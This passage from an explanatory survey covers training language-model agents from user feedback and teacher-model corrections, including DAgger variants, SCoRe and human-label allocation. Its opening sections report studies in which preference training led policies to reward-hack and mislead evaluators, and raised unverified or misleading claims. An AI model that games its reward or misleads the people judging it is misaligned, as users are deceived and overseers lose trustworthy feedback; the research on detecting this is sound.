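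Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward model, a newer Llama model and the full stories. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the reward hacking disappeared. When they cut the stories again but kept the newer model, accuracy barely improved but didn't fall. They didn't repeat the human study or retrain the programming policy, where shortened inputs affected about a third of the problems. Wen and colleagues told them that the limited information was deliberate, since real evaluators often can't check everything.

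So the original experiment is poor evidence that ordinary preference training teaches models to mislead people. People did accept more wrong answers from that policy, but honesty had brought it almost no advantage during training. Live users sometimes lack the information they need to judge an answer, like the reward model that was not given the story. For example, someone who can't see the booking system can judge only whether the confirmation sounds right.

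*Machine Bullshit* (2025) found a related pattern on a different set of tests. Preference training raised the share of responses with a perfect satisfaction rating to more than 80%. On simulated shopping questions, it also increased all four kinds of misleading language the researchers measured, including unverified claims and true but misleading statements.

### Which reactions are worth learning from?

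More recently, researchers have tried to separate informative reactions from polite or uninformed ones. *Learning through Discernment* (2026) recommends trusting a user's judgment only when the user can check the result, and ignoring a reaction when its meaning is unclear. It also recommends adding outcomes that software can verify.

What people do later may be more reliable feedback than what they say at the time. A shopper may thank an unhelpful assistant but buy nothing. A returned item or cancelled booking can reveal a mistake that the user couldn't see during the conversation. These signals take longer to arrive, and *Learning through Discernment* leaves open whether they work over long periods.

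What an agent learns can also depend on the kind of feedback. In *Learning from Online User Feedback for Shopping Agents* (2026), training on shoppers' behaviour mainly improved the agent's recommendations, while training on the corrections they typed during the conversation mainly improved how it dealt with their concerns.

### When a task takes hours

Agents increasingly work in the background for hours before the user sees anything. Jackson and colleagues expect feedback on such work to be less frequent but clearer, because the user judges a complete result. For example, an agent that put off every difficult edit would have little finished work to show at the end. But a finished result can be harder to check than a single edit, so clearer feedback isn't always more accurate.

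Longer tasks also make a short retraining interval less useful. If a task takes 12 hours and the developer updates the policy every five hours, the developer will have released two newer versions by the time the user responds. The feedback is then off-policy, which Cursor's short cycle was meant to avoid. Users also give fewer verdicts per day when tasks are longer, so a large batch takes longer to collect.

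It is also hard to tell from a single verdict which step was wrong. Cursor gives the example of an agent that tries to use a nonexistent tool, gets an error message and carries on. One such mistake among hundreds of tool calls hardly affects the final reward. If the user accepts the result, training may reinforce the mistake along with everything else.

For Composer 2.5, Cursor added feedback on individual steps. Where the model made a mistake, the training system inserts a short hint, such as a list of the available tools, and records how the hint changes the model's probabilities for its next action. It then trains the model to produce the changed probabilities without the hint, at that step only. This is close to an expert label on a state that the learner reached itself. The hints come from the training system rather than from users, since few users would read through hundreds of tool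 calls to find the one that went wrong.

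## Can a stronger model take over the human's part in the loop?

Few people would read hundreds of actions by an agent to find the one that went wrong, but a stronger language model can do it for the price of the computation. A large model then acts as the expert and a smaller one as the learner, usually called the teacher and the student.

### How an agent goes off course

An agent that fixes software bugs may take up to 80 turns. In each turn it writes reasoning and a command, such as one to open a file or run a test. The state is the whole session so far, including the agent's own earlier text. If the agent settles on the wrong file at turn 5, every later turn follows a history that a good demonstration is unlikely to contain.

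Lauffer, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Imitation Learning for Multi-Turn LM Agents via On-Policy Expert Corrections*, measured this distribution shift. They compared two students' sessions on ten bugs with those of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the early-2025 Anthropic model that the students had learned from by behaviour cloning. The distance between the students' histories and Claude's rose sharply from turn 10 to turn 30 and kept rising after that. Random subsets of Claude's sessions stayed close to each other throughout.

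*PivotOPD* (He, Chang and colleagues, 2026) examined when runs go wrong in ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks in which a program can work out the shortest solution from any state. Across three models, 59% of failed runs contained an action that took the agent further from its goal or made the task impossible. The first such mistake typically came around turn 8 to 12 of 30, and the agents then wasted about 20 more turns.

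The researchers replayed 72 of these failures from one model. Correcting the first mistake raised success from 8% to 59%. Leaving the mistake in place and supplying the right action for the next two turns raised it to 58%. Most of these mistakes therefore do little harm if an expert takes over immediately, and this is when training on the learner's own states can help most.

A person could supply the right actions, but it would take a lot of time. Suppose a developer collects 2,560 runs of 30 turns each, and a programmer needs two minutes to write the right action for one turn. Labelling every turn, a query rate of 100% by steps, would take 2,560 hours, or more than a year of full-time work. Two minutes is optimistic, because the programmer also has to read what the agent has done so far.

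### Handing over at a random turn

Lauffer and colleagues call their method on-policy expert corrections. It works as follows:

1. Pick a turn between 0 and 30 at random.
2. Let the student work on a bug until that turn.
3. Hand the session to the teacher, which finishes the job without being told that another model started it.
4. Run the project's unit tests and keep only the sessions that pass all of them.
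5. Drop sessions with long repetitive stretches, such as the same action three times in a row.
6. Train the student on the teacher's turns. The student's own turns stay in the history but don't count as examples to copy.

The teacher labels every turn after the handover and none before it. Lauffer and colleagues trained on one round of handovers, so they didn't update the learner until they had collected the whole dataset.

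Their larger student had 32 billion parameters, and its teacher was Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They tested on SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of 500 real problems from the code-sharing site GitHub.

| Data added to the student's training | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| None | 31.2% |
| 3,000 full demonstrations | 36.0% |
| 961 corrected sessions and 961 demonstrations | 39.0% |
| 961 corrected sessions and 2,000 demonstrations | 40.0% |
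| Corrected sessions, including repetitive ones | 36.4% |
| Corrected sessions, copying the student's turns too | 31.8% |

The model solved 20 more problems out of 500 (4 percentage points) when corrected sessions replaced about a third of its training demonstrations. That is a useful gain, but differences in the test set-up can change a score by about as much. SWE-smith-LM-32B, an earlier model trained only on demonstrations, solved 40.2% according to its developers and 36.4% when Lauffer and colleagues tested it.

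Copying the student's turns removed almost all of the benefit, even though every session had passed its tests. Some of the robot experiments had the same problem. But copying the turns of a smaller, seven-billion-parameter student made no difference.

The researchers also tested whether it matters when the handover happens. They trained the larger student on 372 demonstrations and 372 corrected sessions, each time taking the corrected sessions from a different range of handover turns. The student solved 31.0% of the problems with handovers at turns 0 to 6, 32.4% with turns 7 to 15, and 32.6% with turns 16 to 30. The whole difference is eight problems, so it could easily be chance, though it would make sense for later handovers to help more, since the histories have had longer to drift from the teacher's.

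### Mixing turns within a session

*Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* stays closer to the original algorithm. The teacher labels every turn, so the query rate is 100% by steps. A random draw decides whether the teacher or the student acts. The retraining interval is 512 sessions. The method drops sessions that end without a valid code change, but the change doesn't have to pass any tests.

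The students were Qwen3 models with four and eight billion parameters, and the teacher was a Qwen3 coding model with 30 billion. The table shows the percentage of problems solved, out of 466 from SWE-bench Verified.

| Training | 4 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.2 | 7.7 |
| Reinforcement learning from test results | 11.6 | 8.2 |
| Behaviour cloning | 22.9 | 23.4 |
| On-policy distillation | 23.4 | 26.2 |
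| Student starts, teacher finishes | 24.5 | 27.3 |
| Random mixture of turns | 27.3 | 29.8 |

In on-policy distillation, the student takes every turn, and training moves its probabilities for each piece of text towards the teacher's. This requires the teacher's probabilities, which many companies don't provide. Learning is also slow at first, because a weak student soon reaches states where it can learn little, like the early Super Mario policies that got stuck against an obstacle. After about 3,000 training samples, the smaller student solved 20% of a 100-problem subset when trained with mixed turns and 13% when trained with distillation.

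The comparison with reinforcement learning is less informative, because that method used only 293 training problems, while the others could draw on 2,338.

The teacher's share of the turns never fell below 60% and averaged 72% over the five rounds. The study tested only one schedule for the random mixture, so we can't tell whether a smaller share would have worked better. Random mixing scored about 2.5 points higher than letting the student start and the teacher finish. This held for both students, although the teacher labelled every turn either way.

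### Correcting only the first mistake

Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Student-Centered Distillation Narrows the Agentic Gap Between Small and Large LLMs*, object to labelling every turn as it happens. An agent's step may turn out to be wrong only later, when a search finds nothing useful or the final answer is incorrect. Their method, SCoRe, therefore accepts a longer feedback delay and has the teacher wait until the run is over:

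1. Train the student on full demonstrations for 20% of the tasks.
2. Let it attempt the other tasks alone, from start to finish.
3. If the answer is wrong, show the teacher the whole run and the correct answer. The teacher finds the first wrong step and writes a replacement.
4. Let the student continue from the replacement. If it fails again, repeat the correction, up to five times.
5. Keep the run if the student reaches the correct answer.
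6. Train the student on half of the corrected runs, and use the other half for reinforcement learning.

In one geometry problem, the student confused two angles of an isosceles triangle and got 135° instead of 22.5°. The teacher replaced that step, and the student worked out the rest correctly. One correction per problem was usually enough, so the query rate by steps is low, but the teacher has to read every step to find the mistake.

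During reinforcement learning, the student starts from just before its original mistake instead of from the beginning of the task. It gets a large reward for the correct final answer. Otherwise, it gets 0.5 for making the same correction as the teacher, or 0.1 for a properly formatted step that avoids the original mistake.

The teacher was Qwen2.5-72B. The table shows average scores for a 7-billion-parameter student on the first group of tests and a newer 8-billion-parameter student on the second.

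| Model | Eight maths and fact-finding tests | Four web-research tests |
|---|---|---|
| Student, behaviour cloning | 43.0 | 22.8 |
| Student, cloning and ordinary reinforcement learning | 49.2 | 25.8 |
| Student, SCoRe corrections only | 46.1 | 25.4 |
| Student, full SCoRe | 52.3 | 30.5 |
| Teacher | 51.1 | 27.3 |

Imitating the corrected runs improved on cloning by about three points, and most of the remaining gain came from reinforcement learning. The corrections also helped reinforcement learning by marking where the student should practise. When the student practised from the start of each task instead, its average on the first group fell from 52.3 to 48.4.

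The full method also beat the teacher, which is possible because reinforcement learning rewards correct answers instead of imitation. The teacher judged many of the answers, which could have biased the scores. But when Lyu and colleagues required an exact match on maths tests, SCoRe beat an earlier distillation method by 49.3 to 41.8.

### What is left of DAgger's guarantee?

| | Random handover | Mixed turns | SCoRe |
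|---|---|---|---|
| What the teacher labels | Every turn after the handover | Every turn | The first wrong step |
| Who acts after a correction | The teacher, to the end | Either, at random | The student |
| Which runs count | Those that pass the tests | Those with a valid code change | Those that reach the known answer |
| Rounds of collection | One | Five | One |

DAgger's guarantee requires many rounds of labels on states the student reaches by itself. Lauffer and colleagues acknowledge that their method loses this guarantee, since the teacher's actions shape the states after the handover. The method with mixed turns also loses the guarantee, both because the teacher keeps so much control and because each round trains on only the newest sessions, whereas DAgger's proof relies on all of the data so far.

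Lyu and colleagues prove a bound for SCoRe. If the student takes a wrong step with probability at most ε in the states it reaches itself, its total cost over H steps exceeds the teacher's by at most Hε. This bound is less informative than DAgger's, which it resembles. In their set-up a wrong step costs 1 and a right one costs 0, so a student that errs on a share ε of its steps has an expected cost of Hε by definition. The bound doesn't account for recoverability. Lyu and colleagues also assume that ε is small on the student's own states, and don't prove that training on corrected runs will make it small.

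### How long should the teacher stay in control?

*A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way* (2026) tests teacher interventions longer than a single corrected step but shorter than finishing the whole task. The student hands over to the teacher at a random turn, the teacher acts for a set number of turns, and the student trains on those turns. The study counts everything the teacher produces, including work that never reaches the dataset.

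The table compares the shortest handover that clearly improved the student with the best model trained only on full demonstrations.

| Task | Teacher turns | Change in accuracy | Teacher cost saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering questions from Wikipedia | 2 | +0.5 points | 20% |
| Command-line tasks | 3 | +5.4 points | 83% |
| Household tasks (ALFWorld) | To the end | +1.1 points, possibly chance | 5% |

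On the command-line tasks, accuracy was 7.8 points higher with three teacher turns than with one, and the cost was only 11% higher. One turn may be too short to show how to recover. The extra turns add little cost because the teacher processes the whole history before its first turn and can reuse most of that work afterwards. Similarly, in LazyDAgger, each switch of control adds to the human's burden, so a few longer takeovers are less of a burden than many short ones.

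Continuing until the task was finished brought little further benefit on the first two tasks. Keeping only the successful endings, as Lauffer and colleagues do, had no clear effect on accuracy and didn't save the teacher any work, since the work was already done. On one set of harder bugs in their study, only 12% of the sessions succeeded, so most of the teacher's work was discarded.

Calling the teacher only when the student had failed cut the teacher's cost by 30% on the Wikipedia questions and 42% on the household tasks. When the student also trained on only the teacher's first three to five turns, its accuracy was within 0.14 points of the version that finished every run. The study used a single round of data collection, so the best number of teacher turns might change as the student improves.

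He and colleagues provide another reason to include the turns after a mistake. In their tests, ordinary on-policy distillation lowered the share of failed tasks from 79% to 56%, but failures that followed a wrong turn fell only from 51% to 49%. The student had almost stopped repeating the recorded mistakes, yet it still gave the right action a probability below 1%. Their method trains on the right action at the mistake and on recovery actions over the next few turns. It raised one student's score on SWE-bench Verified by 3.2 points, compared with 0.2 for ordinary distillation.

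### What still needs a person?

A teacher model saves people nearly all the time they would spend writing labels or taking control. But the training still depends on someone's definition of success, such as a set of unit tests or a list of correct answers.

An example from Lyu and colleagues shows how much that definition matters. The student had to find which award the performer of "Smoke on the Water" had earned. It correctly found that members of Deep Purple had won an Ivor Novello Award. The answer key listed the Rock and Roll Hall of Fame, so the teacher marked the step as a mistake and replaced it with a search for Deep Purple and the Hall of Fame. Nothing in the student's earlier searches pointed to the Hall of Fame. The student was therefore learning to prefer one of several reasonable answers because the teacher had access to the answer key. A person reading the question would probably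 have fixed the question instead.

The student can also inherit the teacher's errors. Unit tests filter out errors that make the tests fail, but not clumsy or insecure code that passes. In Lauffer and colleagues' work, some agents got stuck in repetitive loops but still solved the problem, which is why the method needs its extra filter. SCoRe keeps a correction if the student goes on to reach the right answer, but a capable student may reach it despite a bad correction.

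The teacher also finds it hard to locate the mistake. In He and colleagues' tests, the teacher could name several suspect turns in each failed run, and at least one was within a turn of the first real mistake in 77.8% of runs. That is at least twice the rate expected from guessing, but in the other runs the teacher would correct the student in the wrong place.

The strongest available model has no stronger model to learn from. Lauffer and colleagues suggest that its teacher could instead be a model given extra computing time or hints, or human experts. Extra time and hints only help if there is a way to confirm that the result is better.

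### Where should the human labels go?

None of the three main agent methods was tested with a mixture of human and model labels. The evidence on such mixtures comes from simpler tasks, such as classifying posts, where a label takes seconds and doesn't affect what happens next.

A small number of human labels can help a lot on these tasks. *Self-Train, Then Buy* (2026) adapts hate-speech classifiers to new datasets and measures how often they rank a hateful post above a harmless one. With 200 human labels alone, the average was 76.5%. Adding labels that a Llama model was confident about raised the average to 86.5%. The human labels also replaced some of the Llama model's wrong labels.

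People's labels aren't always better than a model's. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), a study of hate speech on TikTok, classifiers trained on 3,800 labels from one model did as well as those trained on 3,800 human labels, or slightly better. Classifiers trained on a second model's labels did slightly worse. About 25,000 model labels cost a tenth as much as the human ones. When those labels came from the first model, three of the four classifiers did better overall than with the human labels.

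Several methods send people the cases where the model is most likely to be wrong:

- Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *HyPAC*, use a model's uncertainty to route each item to a fast model, a slower reasoning model or a person. This cut labelling costs by 78.5% while keeping the error rate below a chosen limit with high probability.
- *AuditoryHuM* (2026) describes sound recordings. One person relabelled the 4% of clips whose model-written labels matched the sound worst. This took 1.1 hours, compared with an estimated 28.2 hours for the whole dataset.
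- *RLTHF* (2025) applies the idea to preference comparisons. A reward model trained on a language model's choices shows which choices are probably wrong. Software reverses the most suspicious ones, and people label the next most doubtful group.

This approach has the same weakness as a robot that asks for help only when it is uncertain. Suppose a teacher model labels 10,000 steps and gets 500 wrong. It is uncertain about 1,000 steps, which include 300 of the errors, and a person has time to check 400 steps.

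| Steps checked | Errors found, on average |
|---|---|
| 400 chosen at random from all 10,000 | 20 |
| 400 uncertain steps | 120 |
| 300 uncertain steps and 100 confident ones | About 92 |

Checking only uncertain steps fixes the most errors, but it gives the developer no information about the 200 errors among the confident labels. Checking the 100 confident steps in the last row would find about two errors, a rough but useful sign that about 2% of the confident labels are wrong. If it found 15, the developer would know not to trust the teacher's confidence.

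Human labels can also guide the models that do most of the labelling. For each new comparison, *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) finds similar ones that people have already judged and shows them to the labelling models as examples. After each round, the developers check the result against a separate set of human labels. That set is especially valuable because the labelling models' mistakes don't affect it.

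For agents, the first human hours are probably best spent on the tests and answer keys. Spending 30 minutes on a faulty test improves the grading of every attempt at that task, whereas spending the same time correcting one step improves only one training example. People could then review a random sample of complete runs, including successful ones, because a bad habit that passes the tests won't appear among the failures. Any remaining time could go to runs that the teacher can't fix. In SCoRe, these are the tasks that the student still fails after five corrections, so software can identify them without relying on the teacher's confidence.
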